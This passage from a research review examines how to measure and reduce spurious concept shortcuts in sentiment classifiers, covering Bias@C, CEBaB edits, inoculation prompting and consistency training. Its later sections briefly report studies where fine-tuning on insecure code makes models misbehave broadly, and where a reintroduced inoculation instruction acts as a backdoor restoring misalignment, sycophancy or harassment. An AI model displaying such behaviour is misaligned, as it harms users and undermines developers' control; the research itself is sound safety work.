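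Zhou and colleagues found this pattern for music in IMDB film reviews. DistilBERT trained on the original data had a Bias@C of 12.07, but its balanced accuracy was 88.93% on reviews that mention music and 91.55% on the rest, a gap of 2.62 points. Solving the two formulas for the separate effects gives a Δ(1) of about 3.4 points and a Δ(0) of about −8.7. Both effects are estimates because the accuracies come from a rebalanced part of the test set.

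A low Bias@C is a good result only if accuracy is also high. A model that is 20 points less accurate on both positive and negative reviews when they mention the concept has a Bias@C of zero, and so does a model that gives every review the same label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They trained Llama 3 8B on filtered reviews and then used reinforcement learning, in which a second network, the reward model, scores the answers. Using a reward model designed to ignore the concept cut Bias@C for music from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy on music reviews also fell from 74% to 56%, which is not much better than guessing between two labels.

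The score is also noisy. With two labels, its standard error is four times that of group-balanced accuracy, or 9.6 points in the 1,000-review example.

### DistilBERT on original and filtered reviews

Zhou and colleagues calculated Bias@C for all twelve sentiment concepts. Besides CEBaB, they trained on 70,117 Amazon shoe reviews, 34,184 Yelp reviews and 14,956 IMDB reviews, with test sets of 2,000 to 8,000 reviews. For each concept, they trained one model on the original data and another on data passed through the one-sided filter. The filter favoured negative labels for shoe size and Yelp service, and positive labels for the other concepts.

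Each cell in the table gives the result for the original data and then for the filtered data. The accuracies are balanced over the labels.

| Concept | Bias@C | Accuracy with concept (%) | Accuracy without concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | 2.11 → −3.77 | 55.94 → 47.76 | 57.94 → 56.75 |
| Shoes: colour | 1.38 → 14.99 | 55.50 → 48.19 | 57.19 → 57.56 |
| Shoes: style | 11.56 → 13.74 | 56.12 → 54.92 | 57.18 → 56.39 |
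| IMDB: acting | 3.70 → 8.69 | 91.24 → 88.67 | 88.49 → 88.87 |
| IMDB: comedy | 2.51 → 5.14 | 91.85 → 90.50 | 91.62 → 90.55 |
| IMDB: music | 12.07 → 8.25 | 88.93 → 89.30 | 91.55 → 90.55 |
| Yelp: food | 3.42 → 3.93 | 97.09 → 97.58 | 93.86 → 93.98 |
| Yelp: service | 2.44 → −3.85 | 97.23 → 95.14 | 93.33 → 90.23 |
| Yelp: price | −0.32 → 5.62 | 94.44 → 94.00 | 94.04 → 96.03 |
| CEBaB: food | −0.71 → 14.94 | 74.12 → 58.14 | 69.48 → 61.17 |
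| CEBaB: service | −0.34 → 13.06 | 74.45 → 61.58 | 69.70 → 67.08 |
| CEBaB: ambiance | −0.90 → 7.02 | 75.68 → 65.96 | 72.62 → 69.60 |
| **Average accuracy** | | 79.38 → 74.31 | 78.08 → 76.56 |

Bias@C moved in the direction of the filter for 11 of the 12 concepts. The two concepts whose filter kept negative reviews are especially good evidence, because their scores fell while nearly all the others rose. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on reviews with the concept and by 1.5 points on reviews without it.

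Most of that fall comes from the datasets with five ratings. CEBaB accounts for 63% of the drop on reviews with the concept and the shoe reviews for another 27%, while accuracy on IMDB and Yelp fell by less than one point on average. Some of the drop on CEBaB probably has a cause other than the shortcut. Filtering on food removed only reviews that mention food, yet accuracy on reviews that don't mention it fell by 8 points, perhaps because the model was trained on less data with a more positive mix of ratings.

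Several results go the other way. For music, filtering lowered Bias@C and slightly raised accuracy on reviews that mention it. Accuracy also rose on Yelp reviews that mention food. Reviews that mention shoe size or Yelp service lean negative in the original data, but the models trained on that data had positive scores for both. Small differences like these may be noise. If the 4,000 Yelp test reviews split evenly into four groups and accuracy is 95%, the standard error of Bias@C is 1.4 points, so the half-point rise in Bias@C for Yelp food isn't evidence of a stronger shortcut.

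Wang and colleagues report larger reversals. They filtered the reviews so that every positive one mentioned the concept, which should raise Bias@C. With an ordinary reward model, however, Bias@C was −20.94 for acting and −10.16 for style. They don't explain why the values are negative. Reinforcement learning may have changed the models in ways that the filter alone would not.

The most extreme case of cancellation comes from outside sentiment analysis. Zhou and colleagues also tested BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. After they filtered the passages about history to keep only one answer, DistilBERT's Bias@C rose from 5.21 to 50.63. Its accuracy was 55.22% with the concept and 57.37% without it, so comparing the two accuracies would barely show the bias. DistilBERT could barely answer the questions to begin with, so it had little genuine evidence to outweigh the shortcut.

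#### Do words for the same concept cluster?

To explain why a shortcut would extend to a whole topic, Zhou and colleagues looked at how the model represents the topic's words. They took the words most strongly associated with size, colour and style, ran them through DistilBERT fine-tuned on the original shoe reviews, and grouped them by how similar their last-layer representations were. The words formed four small clusters, each corresponding to one concept. If "teal" and "maroon" have similar representations, a link the model learns from reviews with one word can easily carry over to reviews with the other.

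This is suggestive, but the test covered fewer than 30 words. It also used the model only after fine-tuning, so pre-training alone could have put the colour words close together. The test doesn't show that the clusters moved towards praise or complaint, which Chew and colleagues did show for "book" and "movie".

### Llama 2 and examples in a prompt

Zhou and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiments with Llama 2 7B, a much larger model.

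| Concept | Bias@C | Accuracy with concept (%) | Accuracy without concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | −1.46 → −7.69 | 57.24 → 51.86 | 59.46 → 59.57 |
| Shoes: colour | 3.87 → 7.93 | 59.07 → 59.43 | 59.62 → 58.54 |
| Shoes: style | 16.01 → 17.31 | 58.89 → 58.14 | 59.54 → 59.91 |
| IMDB: acting | 3.51 → 4.61 | 97.55 → 97.54 | 95.87 → 95.73 |
| IMDB: comedy | 1.23 → 0.40 | 97.55 → 97.19 | 96.30 → 96.79 |
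| IMDB: music | 5.35 → 6.65 | 95.69 → 96.24 | 96.84 → 96.88 |
| Yelp: food | 2.62 → 2.64 | 98.80 → 98.80 | 98.30 → 98.23 |
| Yelp: service | 1.41 → 1.11 | 99.24 → 99.19 | 97.79 → 97.78 |
| Yelp: price | 0.32 → 0.78 | 98.52 → 98.37 | 98.59 → 98.37 |
| CEBaB: food | 3.04 → 3.67 | 75.57 → 65.09 | 74.01 → 61.96 |
| CEBaB: service | −3.44 → 3.12 | 75.21 → 67.22 | 69.58 → 65.05 |
| CEBaB: ambiance | 0.41 → 1.35 | 75.60 → 73.63 | 73.05 → 68.97 |

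For Llama, as for DistilBERT, 11 of the 12 scores moved in the direction of the filter, but the effect was much weaker. Filtering raised the average absolute Bias@C from 3.6 to 4.8 points for Llama and from 3.5 to 8.6 for DistilBERT. Llama's accuracy fell by 2.2 points on reviews with the concept and 1.8 on reviews without it, so little of the loss was specific to the concept. On CEBaB, filtering on food hurt accuracy more on reviews that don't mention food than on those that do.

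Biased examples in a prompt had an even smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues compared balanced prompts with two-sided biased prompts for GPT-3.5, averaging the results over three selections of examples. Switching from balanced to biased prompts lowered accuracy from 76.80% to 76.42% on reviews with the concept, and from 76.37% to 75.58% on reviews without it. No sentiment score changed by more than 3.6 points.

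Some scores changed sign. For shoe size, with negative examples for the concept, Bias@C fell from 0.95 to −2.64, and for service in CEBaB it fell from 0.65 to −2.77. (The paper's text reports the second change for service on Yelp, but its table shows a small rise there.) For music, Yelp food and CEBaB ambiance, the biased prompt lowered the score even though the examples favoured positive labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples is too few to create a strong shortcut. They also prompted GPT-3.5 but fine-tuned two other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting.

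### Are reviews with the concept equally hard?

Bias@C assumes that a model with no shortcut would be equally accurate with and without the concept. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that something very close to this follows if the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer chooses a rating before writing. In their model of this case, among reviews with the same label, the parts of the text that the concept doesn't affect are the same on average with and without it. A classifier that uses only those parts therefore makes predictions that are unrelated to the concept among those reviews. Fairness researchers call this condition equalised odds.

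The condition can change if people read the text before rating it, as CEBaB's crowdworkers did. For instance, when a common cause links the concept to the rating, the predictions of a model that ignores the concept are unrelated to it across all reviews, but not necessarily among reviews with the same label. Veitch and colleagues point out that the two conditions are generally incompatible, so forcing a model to satisfy the wrong one can make it discard useful information.

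Even when the rating comes first, a two-label scale can hide differences in difficulty. Suppose that each review has an underlying favourability and is positive if this is above zero. Favourability has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.5 for reviews that mention music and 0 for the rest. Then 69% of music reviews are positive, compared with 50% of the others. A model that takes no notice of music estimates favourability with a random error, whose standard deviation is 0.5, and predicts "positive" when its estimate is above zero. Its accuracies are:

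| | Mentions music | Does not mention music |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.1% | 85.2% |
| Negative | 81.6% | 85.2% |

Bias@C is about 7.5 points, even though the model uses no shortcut. Positive music reviews tend to be enthusiastic and easy to classify, while negative ones are more often borderline. This score is higher than ten of DistilBERT's twelve scores after training on the original data. Balancing the labels wouldn't help, because the difference in difficulty is within each label.

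Shoe style may be a real case. GPT-3.5 scored 11.58 for style with a balanced prompt, which contained no link between style and the label. DistilBERT scored almost the same (11.56) after fine-tuning on the original reviews. Zhou and colleagues attribute such scores to a bias the model already had, and pre-training could well have taught it that people who mention style are pleased. But the style reviews could also be harder or easier to classify than the others, and the score fits both explanations. Rebalancing the training data, covered later, still left DistilBERT's score for style above 9.

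A change in Bias@C between two models is better evidence of a spurious correlation than either model's score alone, because both models are tested on the same reviews. The difficulty of CEBaB's food reviews therefore can't by itself explain a rise from −0.71 to 14.94. It could still contribute, since a model that has become more likely to give high ratings will make more mistakes on mild complaints than on furious ones.

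### Editing one review

A researcher can control for difficulty much more directly by comparing a review with an edited version of itself. The reviewer, the meal and most of the text stay the same, so the comparison no longer depends on which kinds of review mention the concept. CEBaB contains 585 pairs in which one version includes a complaint about ambiance and the other includes no opinion of it, and 472 in which one version includes praise for ambiance and the other includes no opinion.

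Removing an opinion also changes the true rating, so it is more useful to compare the change in the prediction with the change in the human rating. Abraham and colleagues measured both, using a BERT model they had fine-tuned on the smaller, unfiltered training set.

| Edit | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiance: complaint becomes praise | +0.93 | +1.27 |
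| Ambiance: complaint removed | +0.91 | +0.79 |
| Ambiance: praise removed | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Food: complaint removed | +1.37 | +1.00 |
| Food: praise removed | −1.02 | −0.82 |

If BERT treated any mention of ambiance as a good sign, removing the mention would lower its rating relative to the human rating, whether the mention was praise or a complaint. The differences are −0.12 stars for complaints and zero for praise, so there is very little sign of such a shortcut. The model reacts too strongly when a complaint about ambiance becomes praise. For food, it reacts too weakly to both kinds of removal, which suggests that it underestimates the importance of the opinion rather than favouring the topic. Bias@C can't distinguish between these possibilities. The comparison is rough because the human averages cover the whole dataset, including texts used for training.

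Comparing pairs can also reveal effects that cancel out across reviews. If mentioning ambiance raises the prediction for half the reviews and lowers it for the other half, Bias@C can be zero. Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant only if changing the irrelevant factor leaves every prediction the same. Equal accuracy across groups is necessary for this invariance in the cases their theorem covers, but it is not sufficient.

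#### Using a language model to write the pairs

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tested how much pairing matters. They took a DistilBERT sentiment classifier whose scores should depend little on length and sampled IMDB reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. Comparing the classifier's scores on long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length. When GPT-4o rewrote each review to change its length, comparing versions of the same review correctly gave an effect near zero. Bias@C compares reviews with the same label, so it would avoid the crudest form of this error, but other differences between those reviews could still distort its result.

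Rewriting reviews with a language model can introduce errors, because the model may change more than it was asked to. GPT-4o, for example, corrected typos even when instructed to change something else. Reber and colleagues used this in a second test, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. When they compared each original with its rewrite, starting with a vowel appeared to lower a reward model's score, but the typos caused the difference. Their solution is to rewrite each review twice and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. For ambiance, a researcher would have the language model remove the topic from a review and then put it back. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the original typos don't affect the comparison.

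The method is cheap (two rewrites of 25,000 IMDB reviews cost about $60), and in the typo test it estimated an effect near zero regardless of the number of typos added. The proof that it works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the concept, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the intended change. The first assumption could fail for ambiance if, say, the language model tended to add a compliment whenever it added the topic back.

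#### What paired edits cannot show

Human editors make unwanted changes too. In one CEBaB pair, the original describes "a HOTEL restaurant" and the edited version "an extremely loud restaurant". The edit was supposed to change only the noise, but it also removed the mention of the hotel, and the rating fell from three stars to one. Many edits were extensive. The distances between originals and edits, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), peak around 0.28 and again around 0.77.

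In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that effects measured from such edits are therefore only approximations, and that CEBaB's short reviews and four concepts make it a limited test. They instead specify in advance how concepts influence one another and have a language model write each text from the result. They can then change one concept, hold all the random inputs fixed, and generate the matching text. This gives an exact effect within their artificial system, but the texts are synthetic, and none of their three datasets concerns sentiment.

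CEBaB also has no set of edits that add a neutral remark about the decor, which would be the most direct test of a topic shortcut. Even a perfect set of pairs would measure only how much a mention changes the prediction. How many errors this causes depends on how often reviews mention the concept and how close the model was to changing its answer. Researchers can learn both only from unedited reviews.

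## Restaurant reviews with the ambiance correlation reversed

Wichers and colleagues built their biased set of restaurant reviews to test inoculation prompting, a method meant to stop a model from learning flaws in its training data. Such a method would be very useful because developers often train on flawed data, since better data are expensive or don't exist. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and removes that instruction at test time. The researchers tried it in four settings: the ambiance correlation, code that cheats on tests, agreement with users about arithmetic, and rude replies on Reddit.

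In the ambiance setting, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the two-sided set described earlier, in which ambiance reviews had ratings of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In each prompt, they gave the rating scale's range, listed the concepts in the review and asked for only a number. They measured accuracy on the reversed set, averaged over the five ratings, and repeated the training at least 10 times with different random seeds.

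### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting has four steps:

1. The developer works out which unwanted behaviour the data will teach and writes an instruction that requests it. One of the instructions for ambiance was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
2. The developer inserts this sentence into every training prompt and leaves the reviews and their ratings unchanged.
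3. Fine-tuning goes ahead as usual.
4. At test time, the developer uses the prompt without the sentence, or replaces it with one that discourages the behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues think this works because it removes the pressure to learn the behaviour. If the sentence alone makes the model rate ambiance reviews higher, its predictions already fit that part of the data, so there is less error for training to correct by building the same tendency into the weights.

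The two-feature model from earlier shows how this could happen. There, u is the weight on the sentiment cue s, and v is the weight on the concept c. Suppose the instruction acts as an extra weight g on the concept that is present only during training, so the score is

f = u·s + (v + g)·c.

If the concept agrees with the label 90% of the time, the best total weight for it is 2.20. Without an instruction, v reaches 2.20, which exceeds the sentiment cue's weight of 1.73, so the model gets the counterexamples wrong. If the instruction supplies 1.00, v reaches only 1.20, and the sentiment cue outweighs it once the instruction is removed. If the instruction supplies 2.20, v stays at zero. With an even stronger instruction (g = 3), v would fall to −0.80, and without the instruction, the model would treat a mention of ambiance as evidence of a negative review.

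In the restaurant data, the correlation is perfect and no finite total weight is optimal, so an instruction can only slow the growth of v. For a model that already has the right sentiment weight, an instruction with g = 3 reduces the initial pull on v from 0.255 to 0.040. Longer training should gradually undo this protection. In preliminary experiments on the Reddit and coding tasks, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation worked less well after more training steps, but they suggest a different cause, which is that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the instruction.

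### Accuracy on the reversed reviews

Wichers and colleagues show the accuracies in bar charts and describe the differences in words, without giving the values. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, compared with a model trained on data without it. The inoculated model was also much more accurate than Llama before any fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned something useful about how people rate restaurants, even though every training review fit the shortcut.

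They also tested a simpler fix, training with an ordinary prompt and adding a corrective instruction only at test time. The best corrective instruction they found tells the model that reviews can have any rating from 0 to 4 regardless of category. It made only a small difference by itself, and even the worst inoculation instruction did substantially better. Adding the same corrective instruction at test time slightly improved most inoculated models.

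Of the six inoculation instructions for ambiance, those that described the correlation worked better than those that told the model what rating to give. Saying that ambiance was one of the listed categories also worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance". An instruction that gave the exact ratings (3 or 4 with ambiance and 0, 1 or 2 without) did slightly worse.

#### Instructions about other concepts

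Any fixed sentence in the training prompts makes training differ from testing, and that difference alone might weaken what the model carries over. To check this, Wichers and colleagues trained models with the same kind of sentence about food or shoe size instead of ambiance. These sentences worked much worse, so most of the benefit depends on naming the right concept.

Other tasks show why this control is needed. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examined seven setups, including three from Wichers and colleagues but not the restaurant reviews. In several of them, an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus or honey, also reduced the unwanted behaviour at test time, sometimes as much as a real inoculation instruction did. The model had tied what it learned to a fixed sentence, so without that sentence it showed less of all the behaviour it had learned, often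 including what the developer wanted. Training on thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most cases it also restored some of the unwanted behaviour. The post still concludes that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is genuine.

It also warns against instructions that state the complete rule behind the training answers. A model that follows such an instruction perfectly has nothing left to learn, so training changes very little, and the developer may mistake this small change for a selective repair. The ambiance instruction with exact ratings comes close to stating the complete rule, but it doesn't specify whether a review deserves a 3 or a 4, so the model still has to learn to judge sentiment.

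#### Food without the list of concepts

The list of concepts makes the shortcut easier to learn and gives the instruction an exact word to refer to. In the version with food as the concept and no list, inoculation again did significantly better than all the baselines. This result is more useful for ordinary sentiment data, though the developer must still know before training that food is the problem.

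### Predicting which instruction will work

Fine-tuning a model ten times for every candidate instruction takes a lot of compute. The pressure explanation suggests a less compute-intensive test, measuring how strongly each instruction elicits the shortcut from the model before fine-tuning.

Wichers and colleagues measure this with the score mentioned earlier, accuracy on the aligned set minus accuracy on the reversed set. They average accuracy on reviews with the concept and accuracy on reviews without it, so both kinds of review get equal weight.

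With two labels and complete sets, this score is half of Bias@C. The aligned set contains the positive reviews with the concept and the negative ones without it, and the reversed set contains the other two groups. Subtracting one average from the other gives (Δ(1) − Δ(0))/2. The partly reliant model from the 1,000-review example scores 97% on the aligned groups and 65% on the reversed ones, a difference of 32 points, which is half its Bias@C of 64. Both measures can therefore differ from zero for a model with no shortcut if some groups are harder to rate than others.

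Across the instructions tested, the score before training correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on the reversed set after training. In three other experiments, on code, arithmetic and Reddit replies, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69. The test failed for a model that had not learned to follow instructions, because none of the instructions changed its behaviour before training.

The correlation of 0.90 is a rough estimate. The paper lists nine training instructions for ambiance: six for inoculation, a neutral prompt, and two about food and shoe size. If all nine were used, the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. The neutral prompt and the two unrelated instructions should produce little of the shortcut and give little protection. Those three points could create a high correlation even if the score did not help choose among the six ambiance instructions, which is the choice a developer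 faces.

The test also requires a reversed set. Someone who has one could instead add some of its counterexamples to the training data, although a set large enough for measuring may be too small to change what the model learns.

### An equation for the effect

Wichers and colleagues sketch a theory of inoculation in an appendix. Let T(M, C) be how strongly a model M shows some trait when its prompt contains C. The prompt can be neutral (C₀) or contain the instruction (Cₛ). M₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and M₁ is the model after fine-tuning with the instruction. T\* is the trait level that best fits the training labels.

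The first assumption is that training fits the labels as well as possible. With the instruction present, the trait then ends up at T\* whatever the instruction was:

T(M₁, Cₛ) = T\*.

The second assumption concerns how much of the change carries over to the neutral prompt. They call this fraction k and treat it as roughly constant:

T(M₁, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k · (T(M₁, Cₛ) − T(M₀, Cₛ)).

Combining the two gives

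T(M₁, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k · (T\* − T(M₀, Cₛ)).

So the more strongly the instruction produces the trait before training, the less of the trait the model shows afterwards with a neutral prompt.

As an invented example, suppose the trait is the aligned-minus-reversed score, which starts at 5 points, the training labels reward a score of 60, and k is 0.8. An instruction that raises the score to 40 before training leaves it at 5 + 0.8 × (60 − 40) = 21 afterwards. An instruction that raises it to 60 leaves it at 5, and one that raises it to 75 leaves it at −7, so the model leans slightly against ambiance. Without any instruction, the training and test prompts are the same, and the score rises to 60.

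The equation also applies to wanted traits, so inoculation can stop a model from learning them. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers that each showed two traits. When the answers were playful and brief, inoculating against brevity worked very well, and the model kept almost all of the playfulness. When they were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Asking for playful answers had made the model more empathetic even before fine-tuning, which left less empathy to learn. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites this case as an example of the problem it studies, the loss of wanted traits.

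An inoculated model might similarly learn less about how much praise for a restaurant's decor should count toward the predicted rating. Such praise is real evidence of a high rating, but an instruction to expect higher ratings for ambiance reviews produces some of the same predictions as using that praise. Accuracy on the reversed set wouldn't measure this effect very well, because ambiance reviews there have low ratings and probably contain little praise for ambiance.

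The evidence for a constant k comes from the same experiments with GPT-4.1 mini. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, and somewhat lower where the effects were large. Wichers and colleagues did not estimate k for the restaurant reviews. They note that k depends on the scale used to measure the trait, and they describe the theory as a rough approximation.

### What happens when the instruction comes back

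The first assumption also predicts a drawback. If training brings the trait up to T\* when the instruction is present, putting the instruction back at test time should bring back the shortcut. Wichers and colleagues tested this by adding to the test prompts a statement that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment. With this statement in both models' prompts, the inoculated model was less accurate on the reversed reviews than a model trained without inoculation, so it relied more on ambiance.

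In the two-feature model, this would happen if fine-tuning increased g, the response to the instruction, instead of v. The correlation would still be in the weights, but it would affect predictions only when the instruction was present. This dependence on the instruction is a minor problem for a company that runs a rating system with a fixed prompt, but it matters much more for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts.

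Most of the other evidence on this drawback comes from different tasks. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Inoculation reduced this bad behaviour, but the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training, could still bring it out at test time.

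One solution is to replace the instruction with something users cannot type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) taught models a new token that stood for the unwanted behaviour, used it as the training instruction and deleted it before deployment. They tested this on harmful advice and several other tasks. In the main comparisons, typing the English instruction made at most 8% of answers misaligned after training with the new token, compared with 12 to 32% after a version of ordinary inoculation. They reused three of the four settings from Wichers and colleagues, all except the restaurant reviews. The method failed on two of the three, sycophancy (agreeing with users' wrong answers) and harassment.

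Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used a small set of extra weights instead. They first trained a LoRA correction to produce only the unwanted trait, attached it while a second correction learned the task, and then discarded the first. The first correction serves as g without adding words to the prompt. Prompts that resembled the original instruction brought the unwanted trait back less often and more weakly than after ordinary inoculation, but the plain version of the method also kept less of the wanted trait. A restaurant version would need a LoRA trained only to rate ambiance reviews highly, and a developer could use artificial ratings to train it.

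### What a low score on reversed reviews proves

A model can do badly on the reversed test for reasons other than relying on a shortcut. The two-sided filter removes many complaints about ambiance from the training data, so the model may learn little about how much these complaints lower a rating. Low-rated reviews that mention ambiance may also be hard for any model.

The five-point scale makes low accuracy harder to interpret. A model that uses ambiance to decide which half of the scale a rating belongs in gets 0% accuracy on a completely reversed set, however well it judges sentiment otherwise. Accuracy treats giving a 3 to an ambiance review that deserves a 2 the same as giving a 4 to a furious review, even though the first rating is only one point off. The average error in rating points would show the difference.

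A low score alone therefore doesn't show that the link with ambiance caused the errors. Comparing the model with one trained without the correlation helps, because the same test is used for both models, but other differences between their training sets could explain part of the gap. Comparing inoculated with ordinary training is much better controlled, because the reviews and ratings are the same and only one sentence in the prompt differs. When that sentence restores most of the lost accuracy and similar sentences about food or shoe size restore much less, the loss must have come largely from the link with ambiance. Missing complaints and hard reviews can't explain it, since they affect both models equally.

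A model can also score high on the reversed set by relying on the opposite correlation. In the two-feature model with a second sentiment cue, a model that ignores the concept gets 85% of the counterexamples right. If over-inoculation has pushed v to −0.80, the model gets 98% of them right, but only 72% of the reviews that fit the correlation. Comparing the two on the reversed set alone would therefore favor the worse model. The best inoculated model in the experiment still fell short of the one trained without the correlation, so it shows no sign of a large overshoot, but measuring accuracy on an aligned set would check this directly.

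Scores on this test also depend on how thoroughly the test set reverses the correlation. Wichers and colleagues write that the test set's ambiance reviews have lower sentiment, which could mean that all of them have low ratings or only that most do.

### Consistency training on the same correlation

A later study, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), used a test set that contains only counterexamples. It examined consistency training, which fine-tunes a model to agree with itself, for example when it answers the same question in several ways. This training needs few or no human labels, but it could make a consistently wrong model more so, and Africa and Mani wanted to find out when this happens.

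They deliberately introduced faults into seven open models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, then applied consistency training and measured the faults again. The ambiance shortcut was one of four faults. They filtered CEBaB into 4,038 reviews that fit the correlation and 4,279 that break it, then used 2,019 of the first group to teach the shortcut and all of the second group for testing. Their example prompt doesn't list the concepts in the review, so the shortcut was probably harder to learn than the one in Wichers and colleagues' main experiment.

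The two counts are almost equal, which suggests that ambiance and rating were nearly unrelated before filtering. Their total is more than three times the number of original CEBaB reviews, so most of the texts must be edited versions. If versions of the same review appear in both the training and test sets, a model could match a test review to its training version and repeat that version's rating, which would be right for some edits and wrong for others.

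#### Seven methods

Africa and Mani tested five methods that train the model on new labels it generates itself, and two regularisation methods that directly penalise inconsistency. A run counts as improved if fewer answers follow the ambiance pattern afterwards.

| Method | What it does | Runs that improved | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Keeps the most probable of three answers | 9 of 27 | +2.2 |
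| Diverse decoding | Generates three answers in different ways and lets a ranking model choose | 16 of 25 | −3.9 |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps an answer if it matches one given in another format | 10 of 27 | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its own draft | 14 of 27 | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model score its answer and adds the score to the label | 17 of 27 | −2.7 |
| Activation consistency training | Makes internal activations match on a plain prompt and a biasing one | 6 of 20 | +9.5 |
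| Bias-augmented consistency training | Makes answers match on a plain prompt and a biasing one | 14 of 20 | −13.2 |

(The mean changes are for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The run counts for the first five methods also include the 70B models.)

The label-generation methods had no systematic effect, with 66 of 133 runs improving. The main text gives 173 runs for these methods, but the appendix lists only 123 on the smaller models and 10 on the 70B models. The 173 seems to include the 40 runs of the two regularisation methods. About 50% of runs improved with or without those 40.

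A likely reason for the null result is that the generated labels contained no new information. If the models labelled the other half of the filtered reviews, as the study's design suggests, all of those reviews fit the correlation. A model that used the shortcut and one that judged sentiment would have given them mostly the same ratings, so training on those ratings couldn't favour either rule.

The two regularisation methods moved the mean further, and in opposite directions. Neither result was significant, even before correction for the number of tests (p = 0.115 for both). But the tests could easily have missed a real effect, because after correction a result was significant only if the method improved at least 18 of 20 runs, or at most 2. A method with a 75% chance of improving each run would reach 18 only about 9% of the time. Africa and Mani describe the overall result as "genuine neutrality",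 which seems too strong for a total that combines a mean rise of 9.5 points with a mean fall of 13.2.

It is also unclear what the regularisation methods compared in this setting. Both need pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a biasing cue. In the paper's arithmetic and financial advice examples, the cue is an extra sentence, such as a user's wrong answer. In a restaurant review, the cue is part of the content, and removing it can change the correct rating. The method may be better suited to inoculation, where the cue is a separate sentence. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting*, Gautam and Shah (2026) used bias-augmented consistency training to close the backdoor that an inoculation instruction leaves behind, and reported that it reduced misalignment.

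#### Following the pattern and being wrong

Africa and Mani measure the share of answers that follow the pattern, so lower is better. On a test set of counterexamples, an answer follows the pattern when it puts a review in the wrong half of the scale. The share averaged 40.3% before consistency training, so if it counts both kinds of counterexample, the average model put about 60% of the reviews in the correct half. Unlike accuracy, this measure does not distinguish a 3 from a 4, so small rating errors affect it less.

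This figure can't separate reliance on ambiance from poor rating in general, though. A model that picked one of the five ratings at random would follow the pattern on 40% of the low-rated ambiance reviews and 60% of the high-rated reviews without ambiance, or about half of the total. A model that relied completely on ambiance would follow it every time. The starting average of 40.3% is therefore closer to random rating than to complete reliance on ambiance, and a fall could mean only that the model has become better at rating reviews. Subtracting the error rate on an aligned set, as Wichers and colleagues do in effect when they score instructions, would separate the two explanations.

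The largest models changed the most. On the two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, 9 of 10 label-generation runs improved, by an average of 25.5 points, compared with 57 of 123 runs on the smaller models. Larger models may be better at using their own answers to correct a shortcut. But each model had only one random seed, and the five methods appear to have started from the same two biased models, so the ten runs are much weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be.

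## Finding and labelling the groups when nobody has marked the concept

Overall accuracy and per-class average accuracy need only a rating for each test review. Group-balanced accuracy, worst-group accuracy and Bias@C also need a concept label, which records whether the review mentions the concept. Without it, a researcher can't separate low-rated reviews that mention ambiance from other low-rated reviews, and so can't calculate the accuracy for each group.

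Most datasets have no group labels. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) distinguishes two settings. In the first, researchers have group labels only for a validation set, which they use to tune the training method. In the second, they have none. Some methods that train without group labels still belong to the first setting. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) points out that they are tuned on a small number of group-labelled examples, and that this is critical to their worst-group accuracy.

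### Asking people

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.35 per batch of ten examples to label the concepts in CEBaB. At that rate, five votes on each of 2,000 test reviews would cost $350. That is affordable, but labelling millions of training reviews the same way would not be. Even in CEBaB, only 10,849 of the 15,089 texts have ambiance labels, and for 203 of those no option got three votes.

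Workers sometimes disagree because the concept is ambiguous, not because they are careless. For the text "Every request was honored and very friendly staff," three workers could not tell what it implied about the food, and two thought it was positive. If one of the three had chosen positive instead, the text would have been labelled a food review.

### A language model as annotator

Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to label their shoe, film and Yelp reviews. They first asked it which concepts each text contained and counted the answers. From the most frequent concepts, they chose those that should not affect the sentiment. They then gave ChatGPT the list of chosen concepts and five worked examples, and asked which of those concepts each review contained. They did this twice for every review and kept only the labels that matched.

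To check the labels, they had ChatGPT annotate "service" in CEBaB, where human labels exist. ChatGPT was almost as reliable as a person for this concept, matching the human labels 90.4% of the time, compared with an average agreement of 92.9% among the five human annotators. But the experiments on CEBaB used the human labels, so the check covers none of the data that ChatGPT labelled for the experiments. Concepts such as "style" in shoe reviews or "comedy" in film reviews could easily be harder to label.

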